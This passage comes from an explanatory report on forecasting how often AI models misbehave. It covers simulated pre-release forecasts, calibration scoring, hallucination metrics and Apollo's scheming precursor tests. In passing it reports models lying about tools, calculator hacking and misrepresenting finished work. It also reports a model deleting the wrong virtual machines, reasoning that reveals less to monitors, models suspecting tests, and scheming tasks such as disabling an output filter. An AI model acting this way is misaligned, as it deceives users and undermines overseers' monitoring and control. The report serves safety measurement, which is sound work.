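| Presenting invented facts as true | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 | +99.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 | +57.0 |
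| Concealing uncertainty | 339.0 | 244.0 | 246.8 | +13.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 22.6 | 45.0 | 17.6 | −10.3 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 | −97.4 |
| The other fifteen together | | | | about +2 |
| Total | | | | +64.6 |

Invented facts, lying about tools and calculator hacking account for about four-fifths of the total difference, ignoring signs. Simulation would have won if the study had left out invented facts, but would have lost by 162 instead of 65 if it had left out lying about tools. The difference for all eleven kinds of disallowed content together, including hate, extremism and self-harm, is less than 1, so the methods tied on these.

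The forecasts did not beat the baseline, but one release is not enough to tell whether the method has skill. The test covered twenty behaviours, and a handful of common ones dominate the score. Answering the question would take several more releases, each with its forecasts fixed in advance.

### What changed between registration and publication

The researchers deposited their first forecasts on the Open Science Framework, a public registry for research plans, on 6 March 2026. After the release they made the simulation more realistic and deposited new forecasts on 20 April. They kept the same behaviours, measuring period, hypotheses, score and tests. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April, so the new forecasts were still blind to them.

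The dates appear slightly inconsistent even for the first deposit. Williams and colleagues say that it preceded the release, but counting back seven days from the start of the measuring period gives a release date of 5 March. Time zones might explain this, and a day makes no difference to the results, but a public record should include the hour so that readers can settle such questions.

Once they had seen the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes in the baselines. One was a programming error in the rates they had estimated from the challenging prompts. The other was a copying error: they had registered GPT-5.2's rate of invented facts as 74 per 100,000 when it was 267.7. Both mistakes had made simulation look better. Williams and colleagues give the results at each stage:

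| Stage | Better than old rates | p | Better than challenging prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The copying error shows how fragile the comparison with the old rates is. With the wrong figure of 74, simulation beat the old rates by an average of 7.8 nats per 100,000 replies, but with the correct figure it lost by 3.2. Redoing the calculation with each figure shows that the error accounts for the whole change.

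The comparison with the challenging prompts has a p-value of 0.047, just below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. With nine behaviours there are 2⁹, or 512, ways to assign the signs, and 24 of them favour simulation at least as much as the real result does. But the threshold has its usual meaning only if researchers fix the whole analysis before seeing the data, and here they corrected the baseline afterwards. They say nobody should call the result confirmatory, but it is a reason to run the test again. The team registered the analysis behind the 0.006 figure without seeing the outcomes, but that analysis used a faulty baseline. Only the March row has forecasts finished before release, and neither of its comparisons is significant.

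The researchers deserve credit for the corrections, because both made their method look worse. The corrections also illustrate why researchers should check the baseline as carefully as the forecast.

The challenging-prompts baseline was weak. To turn test scores into rates, the researchers fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the test scores and real rates of three earlier models, which is very few points, and used it to predict a rate for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 failed none of the challenging prompts for non-violent crime, so the line gave a rate of 0.7 per 100,000. Simulation gave 12.0, and the measured rate was 11.4. Nearly all of simulation's final advantage came from non-violent crime, extremism and sexual content, and GPT-5.4 also had a perfect test score on extremism.

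### Simulation errors and changes in use

A forecast can fail because the simulation differs from the real product or because people start asking for different things. Williams and colleagues separated these two causes by running GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own conversations, which they could do only after release.

Suppose the real rate of some behaviour is 40 per 100,000. The 5.4 → 5.4 simulation gives 20, and the 5.4 → 5.2 simulation, which is the forecast, gives 30. The 5.4 → 5.4 run uses the right model and the right conversations, so its error, a factor of 2, must come from the simulated environment. The gap between 20 and 30, a factor of 1.5, comes from the change in conversations. The two errors partly cancel, so the forecast is wrong by a factor of only 1.33.

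In the real data, the largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect this was mainly because they generated the simulated replies with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT's users, a mismatch they have since fixed. Engineers have more hope of reducing errors in the simulation than errors that come from what the public asks, which they cannot control.

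A developer can also estimate the environment's bias before release by simulating the *old* model on its own conversations and comparing the result with its real rate. For harassment, the simulation of GPT-5.2 gave 37.6 per 100,000, while the real rate was 56.0. Scaling up GPT-5.4's forecast of 36.5 in the same proportion gives 54.4, much closer to the measured 63.4. But across the nine kinds of content for which both figures are available, this correction improves four forecasts, worsens four and leaves the extremism forecast unchanged.

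Changes in use mattered less in this trial, but they may matter more in others. The sample of GPT-5.2's conversations ended on 31 January, almost six weeks before the measuring period began. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period to reduce seasonal effects, but later concluded that the most recent conversations might have worked better. All four models were also similar products. If a release adds a new ability, such as controlling the user's computer, old conversations will contain no requests to use it, and the researchers warn against assuming that the method would still work.

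### Simulating the tools

The environment is hardest to reproduce when the model uses tools. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands in one task, reading files, changing them and sending requests over a network. The files have changed by the time the developer runs the simulation. The developer also can't safely run the unreleased model on the live systems, because it might delete data or leak secrets, which are the harms the forecast is supposed to anticipate.

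Williams and colleagues had another language model play the part of the tools. When the agent issues a command, this tool simulator writes what the command would probably have returned. They tested it on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent, and gave the simulator four aids:

- the original record of the task, so that a repeated command gets the same answer, including any network failure
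- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can run commands safely
- a searchable collection of past commands and their results
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 two continuations of the same task, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. Without the aids, it picked the simulated continuation 11.6% of the time. With all four aids, it did so 49.5% of the time, about as often as it would by guessing.

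This is a large improvement, but fooling one judge is a limited test. GPT-5.4 both judged the results and simulated the tools, so the judge may share the simulator's blind spots, and the researchers had spent eight rounds tuning the instructions for both. A more direct test is to compare the rates of misaligned behaviour in simulation with the real ones. OpenAI did this by having GPT-5.4 repeat its own coding tasks with simulated tools, and found that the rates matched "just about, within error bars".

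### WildChat, a public substitute

Outsiders cannot run these tests on OpenAI's private logs, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to publication in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues had three newer models each answer 100,000 WildChat prefixes and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real use. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent private data. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat simulations correctly predicted which would misbehave less, which is better than chance but not reliable enough for choosing a model.

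Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, look more closely at where the substitute fails. They added two older models and found that 95% of the WildChat estimates fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That margin is wide, but the estimates can still distinguish a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 replies from one that occurs once in 500. The simulation also reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the real rate, although the old conversations contained no examples of it.

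The estimates were much worse for six behaviours that the researchers associate with tool use and longer tasks, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work. By one raw measure, the errors for these behaviours were about 37 times larger. This is unsurprising, since about two-thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting.

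Outside evaluators are also at a disadvantage because developers rarely show them a model's full reasoning. When the graders could not see the reasoning, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled, presumably because graders can hardly detect concealed uncertainty without seeing the reasoning.

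An outsider can therefore use WildChat to make a rough forecast for an ordinary chatbot, but not to verify it. Sheahan and Carroll could calculate their errors only because they work at OpenAI and could see the real rates.

### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has also used the method in its system cards. In the card for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, OpenAI called the method experimental and said its estimates were sometimes significantly biased. The simulation suggested that GPT-5.5 would present invented facts as true more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI suspected a false alarm, because removing personal details from conversations may cause grading errors. The card also covered internal coding tasks, in which OpenAI's monitor rates misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Both models reached level 3 in about 0.01% of tasks.

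For the next release, in July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) instead leads with the difference between simulations of the flagship GPT-5.6 Sol and of GPT-5.5, so that shared biases cancel. OpenAI forecast that Sol would produce about as much disallowed content overall as GPT-5.5, but with 40% more sexual content (70 per 100,000 replies, up from 50) and roughly 40% fewer bad responses on mental health. It also forecast that Sol would conceal uncertainty 10% less often and misrepresent its work about 30% less often.

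OpenAI identified these four changes with a test that gives a false alarm up to 10% of the time, and did not adjust for the number of behaviours tested. If it tested about twenty, as in the GPT-5.4 study, one or two of the four could be due to chance.

The card also reports a test of the simulation itself, in which OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 on its own conversations and compared the result with its real rates. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. This is useful to know before a release, but the test measures only the error that comes from the simulated environment and cannot show how use will change.

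The card does not verify the April forecasts. OpenAI explains that it had changed its simulation so much that GPT-5.5's real rates were no longer comparable with them, and promises to make such checks a priority in future. In April, the company forecast about 56 harassing replies per 100,000 for GPT-5.5. In July, it forecast 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, yet it found no significant difference in harassment between the two models. Most of the fall must therefore have come from a change in measurement, and a reader who compared the two cards would wrongly conclude that harassment had fallen by 85%.

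A developer can avoid this by running the frozen graders once more after release, as step five of OpenAI's own method requires.

The July card comes closest to a verified forecast on coding inside OpenAI. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would reach level 3 more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI defines this level as misbehaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one real case, a user authorised the deletion of three virtual machines, and the model, unable to find them, wiped three others. When OpenAI monitored real use of the model by staff, it saw increases "of similar magnitude" to the simulated ones. This is encouraging, but the statement gives no rates to compare, and some of the prefixes came from staff using a near-final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the simulation was only partly a prediction.

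In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a forecast for internal coding only. GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each continued the same 54,218 tasks. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's continuations at level 3 or above, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. If the two models were equally prone to such behaviour, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 0.1% of the time. A later addition to the card gives a similar comparison for the smaller GPT-6 Sol, with 42 flags against 66 on 50,319 tasks. A gap that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

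A bigger worry than chance is that the monitor may have missed a larger share of misbehaviour in Astra than in earlier models. The monitor judges misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI reports elsewhere in the card that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did. If the monitor did miss more, that would explain part of the fall from 73 to 34. Astra also said more often than its predecessor that it suspected it was being tested, a problem discussed in a later section. The simulated tools had also become somewhat easier to spot. The judge, by now GPT-5.6 Sol, mistook the simulated version for the real one 42.6% of the time.

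The section on forecasting does not compare any of the July forecasts with measured rates. So from April to September 2026, OpenAI published forecasts with three major releases but did not compare any of its ChatGPT forecasts with a measured rate. (OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November.) The GPT-5.4 study is much more informative for judging the method because it includes the outcomes.

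### Models from other developers

Sheahan and Carroll also applied the public version of the method to other companies' models. They had 15 models from four developers answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and used GPT-5.4 to flag replies that contained anything misaligned, without specifying what counted. They then compared the resulting ranking of models with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, and the two methods agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 possible pairs.

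Such close agreement is surprising, because one method uses everyday chat and the other uses staged provocations. The researchers suggest that ordinary conversations may carry a signal about dangerous behaviour, or that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect everyday faults such as poor handling of uncertainty. They do not know which explanation is right, and the answer matters for forecasting serious harm from ordinary use.

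They also acknowledge that an OpenAI model may favour other OpenAI models when grading. To check, they repeated the ranking with o3 as the judge and got almost the same order. But o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this does little to rule out favouritism. A judge from another company would have been a better test.

A ranking of this kind is not yet a forecast, because it gives no rate for a stated product and period. Williams and colleagues urge other laboratories to measure how well public conversations predict the behaviour of their own models. WildChat consists of conversations with ChatGPT, so it may suit OpenAI's models better than other companies' models, and only a company with its own logs can check whether it does.

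## Scoring predictions of single answers and of other tests

Stopping a harassing reply requires predicting what the model will do with a particular prompt. An accurate forecast that GPT-5.4 will produce 63 harassing replies in every 100,000 would not identify which replies to stop. A separate program can make the prediction for each prompt, or the model can state how sure it is of its own answer. Evaluators have also tried to predict the results of one test from those of another, usually because the test being predicted measures something dangerous that they want to anticipate.

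### Predicting failure prompt by prompt

An assessor is a program that predicts whether a model will fail on a given prompt. To build one, a developer runs the model on several thousand prompts, records whether each reply was acceptable, and trains a second, usually much smaller program to estimate the chance of an acceptable reply from the prompt alone. The assessor doesn't need to know how to answer the prompts. For example, it might learn that a chatbot usually fails to multiply seven-digit numbers, even if the assessor can't multiply them either.

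*Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, the source of the six imaginary cars, sets out a research programme around such predictors. It defines a model's unpredictability as the best expected score, under a proper scoring rule, that any predictor of a given type can reach with a given budget of data and computing power. Unpredictability therefore depends on the predictor, since failures that look random to a simple program may follow a pattern that a better one can learn. Some unpredictability may be impossible to remove. If random sampling makes a model succeed on a prompt 70% of the time, even a perfect forecast of 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.21.

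A model that always fails is perfectly predictable, so predictability alone does not make a model useful. The paper therefore proposes a validity envelope, the largest set of situations in which the model performs well enough and the predictor's error is small enough. An operator would use the model inside the envelope and refuse requests or call for help outside it.

Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) built the *PredictaBoard* benchmark to measure how large the envelope is in practice. They took the published results of 41 language models on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, and trained twelve simple assessors for each model, which gave 492 model-assessor pairs. The assessors saw only the text of the question.

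Most of the assessors learned very little. One measure was the chance that an assessor gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure, which would be 0.5 if it were guessing. Most assessors were near 0.5, and the best came close to 0.7. The best were near 0.15 on Winkler's score, which measures skill relative to always forecasting the model's average accuracy.

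The benchmark also measures the share of questions a model can answer when the assessor must keep the error rate below a set limit. With a limit of 20%, the best pairs of model and assessor did well, but this was not very demanding because the best model was already right 75% of the time. The share fell steeply at limits of 10% and 5%, and with stricter limits it was close to zero for every assessor. It was also lower on a second set of questions that the assessors had not trained on, and different pairs did best there.

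These assessors were only meant as a starting point, and a stronger program might do much better. People are not an obvious alternative, since Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a study in which human players barely beat random guessing at predicting when GPT-4 would be right. The bigger difficulty for safety is that the error limits would have to be much lower. A model that harasses users in 63 replies out of 100,000 is already far below a 5% limit, and nobody has yet shown that assessors work at such low rates.

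### Refusing or escalating risky prompts

Suppose a developer nevertheless has a good assessor for harassment. It can answer a prompt, refuse it, or escalate it by having a person check the reply before the user sees it. The developer decides that a harassing reply does 1,000 units of harm, that a check costs 5 units and misses one harassing reply in ten, and that refusing a harmless request costs 20. If the chance of harassment is *p*, the expected costs are:

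- answer: 1,000*p*
- escalate: 5 + 100*p*
- refuse: 20(1 − *p*)

Answering is cheapest when *p* is below about 0.56%, refusing is cheapest above 12.5%, and escalating is cheapest in between. For 100,000 prompts, this might give:

| Estimated chance | Prompts | Harassing replies if all answered | Action | Harassing replies that reach users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 97,900 | 10 | Answer | 10 |
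| 1% | 2,000 | 20 | Escalate | 2 |
| 30% | 100 | 30 | Refuse | 0 |
| Total | 100,000 | 60 | | 12 |

The assessor cuts harassment by four-fifths, but it requires 2,000 checks and leads to 70 refusals of harmless requests. The total loss falls from 60,000 units to about 23,400.

The result depends heavily on the lowest estimate. If the true chance in the first group were 0.05%, about 49 harassing replies would reach users from that group alone. The assessor would still have ranked the three groups correctly, so a developer who checked only the ranking would not notice the error. Checking the calibration takes a lot of labelling, because even 20,000 replies from the first group should contain only about two cases if the estimate is right and about ten if the true chance is 0.05%.

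The refused prompts have no replies to grade, so the developer can have the model answer a random sample of them and grade those replies without sending them to anyone. The developer should also say whether its forecast for the whole deployment is the 60 per 100,000 without the assessor or the 12 per 100,000 with it.

### Scoring a model's stated confidence

A model can also act as its own assessor. Evaluators sort its answers into groups, or bins, by stated confidence (0–10%, 10–20% and so on), and usually summarise the results as the expected calibration error:

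sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Expected calibration error summarises a reliability diagram in one number, with 0 being perfect. It is not a proper score. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on each of 50 questions and a 50% chance on each of another 50. If it states those chances, its expected calibration error is about 0.045, all of it due to luck. If it says 70% every time, the error falls to about 0.033, because luck averages out more in one bin of 100 than in two bins of 50. The constant 70% therefore gets the better result, even though it hides which questions are hard. The Brier score ranks the two correctly, with 0.17 for the true chances and 0.21 for the constant 70%.

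With a very large sample both calibration errors would shrink to zero, so evaluators should report the measure only beside a proper score.

### Why models guess

Most benchmarks do not require models to state their confidence. They give one mark for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 marks more on average than "I don't know".

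Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements, persist because of this kind of grading. They compare the models to students who guess in a hard exam. Some errors arise in pre-training because the model can't distinguish every false statement from a true one. Developers then refine and choose models by their results on tests that reward guessing.

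A marker can discourage guessing by deducting *c* marks for each wrong answer. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above *c*/(1 + *c*), which is 50% for a deduction of one mark and 90% for a deduction of nine. Like the earlier safeguard example, this marking scheme is proper but not strictly proper, because an answer shows only that the model's confidence is above the threshold.

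The scheme can work only if models have some indication of when they are likely to be wrong. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that they do, at least for larger models on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to change how they score answers, because adding another hallucination test will do little while those benchmarks still reward guesses. AA-Omniscience, a test from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, partly meets this aim. It began with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and it counts towards the firm's general ranking of models.

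The test also has a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

It is meant to show how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer. Leading models differed widely on this measure in late 2026. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the two OpenAI figures below, and its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives the figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The Gemini models are Google's.

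| Model and effort setting | Month | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | November | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, maximum | November | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | October | 4% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate of 59% is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right, not among all questions. Astra had the second-highest accuracy of any model on the test. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, for example, got 68% of the questions right and had a main score of 46, so it must have got 22% wrong. It did not get the remaining 32% right, so its hallucination rate was 22/32, or about 69%.

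By the same arithmetic, Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong. In every 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gave roughly nine more right answers and 17 more wrong ones than Carbon. Someone who can easily check the answers may prefer Fable 5.1, but Carbon is the better choice for someone who can't, if a wrong answer does them more than about half as much harm as a right one does good.

A model that declined every question would score 0%, so a low rate does not show that a model knows much either. In September, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

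The hallucination rate also does not measure calibration, because the test does not record confidence percentages. It counts a wild guess that turns out wrong the same as a mistake made with good reason to be confident. But it can distinguish models with the same accuracy. In Jackson, Keating and colleagues' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), GPT-5 and Grok 4 were both right 39% of the time, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%.

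Companies also publish their own hallucination rates, which may measure something else. Fortune (2026) used archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra to show that the model's published hallucination rate changed from 4.2% to 2% on the day of release. The figure for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the model's performance. That may well be true, but without a dated record of the definition and method, readers can't tell whether OpenAI corrected an error or chose a more flattering way to measure the rate.

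### Training on a proper score

If grading teaches models to guess, better grading might teach them to be honest about their uncertainty. Developers now train many models to reason before answering, and reward them when the final answer is correct. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence *q* as well, and subtracted a Brier penalty from the reward:

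reward = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²

Here *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 80% confidence, a right answer earns 0.96 and a wrong one earns −0.64.

It may seem that a model could exploit this by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong, with a confidence of zero, to avoid any penalty. It would gain nothing by doing so. If an answer has a chance *p* of being right, the expected reward is

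*p* − [(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)] = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The best confidence to state is therefore *q* = *p*. This gives an expected score of *p*², so the best answer is the one most likely to be right. A deliberately wrong answer scores zero, which is less than the expected score of any answer that might be right.

The log score lacks this property. With an honest confidence, the expected reward would be *p* + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), which is negative whenever *p* is between zero and about 65%. If the model's best answer had a 50% chance of being right, it would do better to give a wrong answer deliberately and report 0% confidence. The log score suits forecasts of rare misbehaviour, for the reasons given in an earlier section, but here the forecaster can also change the outcome by choosing its answer. The Brier penalty is also safe only at the right weight. If a developer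 doubled it to make calibration count for more, the expected reward would be *p*(2*p* − 1), and deliberate errors would earn more reward than honest attempts whenever *p* was below 50%.

Damani and colleagues tested the method, which they call RLCR, on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with public weights. They trained the model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of those paragraphs so that the model would often lack the information it needed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other question sets on general knowledge, science and mathematics.

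| | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | Other sets: accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained with the ordinary reward was right 63% of the time, and its calibration error and Brier score were both 0.37. A model that claimed to be 100% sure of every answer would get the same figures, so the stated confidence did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

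A model that was right 62.1% of the time and always said "62%" would have a Brier score of 0.235. The RLCR model scored 0.21, which is a skill of only about 0.1. It had learned how often it was right overall, but was still not very good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

Asking the model to reason about its uncertainty, without changing the reward, helped much less, reducing the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.34. Damani and colleagues did far better with a separate assessor, a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B trained to read each question and the first model's answer and estimate the chance that the answer was right. Its calibration error was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other sets. Reading the answer gives such an assessor an advantage over those in PredictaBoard, but the developer has to run two large models instead of one.

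RLCR gave similar results when the researchers trained the model on mathematics problems. The calibration error was 0.10, compared with 0.26 for the ordinary reward, and accuracy was almost the same. In a variant, they first showed the model 500 worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty. This improved calibration further, but accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, from 50.9% with plain RLCR. By June 2026, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) was presenting RLCR as a drop-in replacement for the ordinary reward. But the published results are for a small model, so they do not show how well RLCR works on the largest ones.

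### Confidence about facts and forecasts of conduct

RLCR's calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.21 when the questions changed, even though the new questions also had right answers. Harmful conduct differs much more from the original questions, because a reply can be both true and harmful. A model could be perfectly calibrated by giving instructions for making a poison with 95% confidence and being right 95% of the time, even though it should never have written them.

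Calibration about facts is therefore no evidence that a model can predict its own misconduct. To get such evidence, a developer would have to ask the model before each reply how likely a named grader is to flag the reply as, say, harassment, and then score those probabilities against the grader's labels. The log score would suit this, with the model's average rate of harassment as the baseline. The developer should use the predictions only for testing, because a model rewarded for accurate predictions could improve its score by harassing people whenever it had said it would.

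Assessors need the same kind of test. Pacchiardi and colleagues say that others could apply PredictaBoard to safety benchmarks, but its first version tests only predictions of whether answers are correct.

### Predicting one test from another

Several developers' safety policies rely on precursor tests, which measure simpler abilities that a dangerous ability is thought to require. If models start to pass a precursor test, the developer has time to prepare before a model fully has the dangerous ability. This works only if results on the precursor test predict the dangerous ability. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) is a rare attempt to check whether they do.

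Apollo, an organisation that tests AI models, studies scheming, in which a model secretly pursues a goal that conflicts with what its developers or users want. In May 2024 it designed precursor tests for two abilities: reasoning about oneself and reasoning about what someone else knows. In a typical task for the first, the model has to send an email containing a certain word, and must work out that a filter is altering its own output and switch the filter off. In one task for the second, the model has to order supplies for a baby's gender-reveal party without letting the parent learn the sex beforehand.

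In December 2024 Apollo published tests of scheming itself. These give the model a goal, let it discover that its developers want something different, and record whether it uses deception or sabotage. Both sets of tests had easy, medium and hard versions, with more hints in the easier ones. Apollo later ran each of 22 models 100 times on every test and compared the success rates.

Apollo first looked for a pair of thresholds that could serve as an alarm, such that no model scoring below the first on the precursors would score above the second on scheming. It tried 100 pairs at each level of difficulty. Some pairs missed few models, but often only because the scheming threshold was so high that hardly any model could reach it. Many of the more useful pairs missed models that schemed. Apollo judged the error rates unacceptable for high-stakes decisions.

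It then fitted straight lines to predict scheming scores from precursor scores, but these explained little of the variation. The easy precursor tests had some predictive value, while the hard ones had none or predicted in the wrong direction. Apollo's explanation is that the hard versions depended on a single unlikely insight. Without a hint, even very capable models seldom check whether something is altering their output. They therefore scored zero on the filter task, and a developer who took that score as reassurance would have been misled.

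General ability is a baseline for this kind of prediction. Across the models, a general intelligence score correlated at 0.82 with the precursor results but only 0.41 with the scheming results, and the second correlation was not statistically significant. General ability therefore accounted for about a sixth of the variation in scheming scores (0.41 squared is 0.17). A precursor test that predicts scheming no better than this gives a developer no more information about it than an ordinary benchmark would.

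Apollo presents the study as a research note, less rigorous than a full paper, and it used few tests. The scheming tests also measured a mixture of what models can do and what they tend to do, and a test of ability may predict a tendency poorly. On the other hand, Apollo chose its thresholds and fitted its lines after seeing all the results, which should have made the precursors look better than they would have in a real forecast. Apollo recommends testing for the dangerous ability directly wherever possible. Developers who still use precursors could write down the scheming score they expect before running the scheming test, which would build up a record of how reliable their alarms are.

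## Forecasting rare and severe failures

Testing directly for a dangerous behaviour, as Apollo recommends, works only if the behaviour occurs in the test. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would probably not include this failure, but it would occur about a hundred times in a service that handles a billion conversations. To forecast such a failure, a developer has to draw conclusions from tests in which it never happened.

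### What a clean test rules out

If a model fails in a fraction *p* of conversations, independently of one another, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* conversations is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*)

If a model fails with probability *p* on each of *n* independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is about 5% when *np* is 3. The chance is lower if the model fails more often than 3/*n*. When *n* trials produce no failures, the rule of three therefore puts an upper bound of about 3/*n* on the failure rate, with 95% confidence.

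A million conversations without a failure put an upper bound of about 3 in a million on the failure rate, which is 30 times the rate in the example. If the true rate is one in 10 million, *np* is 0.1, and the chance that a million conversations include at least one failure is 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%. The developer would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

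The bound rises to 4.7/*n* if the test contains one failure and 6.3/*n* if it contains two. It also rises if the grader misses failures. A grader with 50% recall doubles the bound for a test with no detected failures from 3/*n* to 6/*n*. When conversations come in groups, *n* should be the effective number of independent conversations, which is smaller than the total.

The rule of three applies to failures that the tester knows how to recognise. Williams and colleagues also wanted to bound the rate of any kind of misbehaviour that nobody had yet listed. They assumed that their audit would find any new kind that occurred at least ten times in a sample of about 700,000 replies, and that there were at most ten new kinds. To keep the chance of missing any of them to 5%, they allowed each a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. A misbehaviour expected to occur 20 times in the sample has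 about that chance, so the bound is 20 in 700,000, or 2.9 per 100,000.

The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kinds of misbehaviour. If the assumptions hold, any that existed were probably rarer than 2.9 per 100,000. The same method would give a threshold of 10 per 100,000 for a pre-release audit of 200,000 simulated replies. If the audit of real conversations had instead looked for one known misbehaviour with a perfect grader and found no cases, the bound would be 0.43 per 100,000.

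The threshold depends far more on the assumption about the auditor than on the limit on the number of new kinds. Allowing for a hundred new kinds instead of ten raises the threshold only to 3.4. Williams and colleagues assumed perfect recall, meaning that the audit would find every new kind with at least ten cases in the sample. If the auditor recognised only half of all cases and still needed ten, the threshold would double to 5.7. If it could not recognise a certain kind of lie at all, no sample would be large enough to find that kind.

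The evidence for the audit's recall is that it would have found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence from one fairly common behaviour. A developer could get better evidence by planting known misbehaviours in the sample at various frequencies, without telling the auditors, and counting how many kinds they find.

### Why testing cannot establish very low rates

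Engineers faced this problem when computers took over the control of aircraft and nuclear reactors. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli worked out how long a test would take. A typical requirement was at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. Software that just met it would fail about once in 10 billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait 1.1 million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years.

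Testers normally repair each fault they find, so they might extrapolate from the improvement in reliability. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

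Counting the faults found does not help forecast how often a system will fail, because some faults hardly ever cause a failure. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, whereas removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. Similarly, a team that uses unusual prompts to make a chatbot fail a hundred times may have found no failure that ordinary users will ever encounter.

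Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for slow systems that can be tested quickly. If a program receives one input a day in use and testers can try an input every tenth of a second, the million-year test would take 1.3 years. A chatbot partly fits this exception, because its developer can run thousands of copies at once. A billion clean replies would put an upper bound of 3 in a billion on the failure rate. But somebody has to judge the replies, and Butler and Finelli warned that checking answers often takes longer than producing them. A grader that wrongly flagged 0.05% of harmless replies would also raise 500,000 false alarms in a billion such replies.

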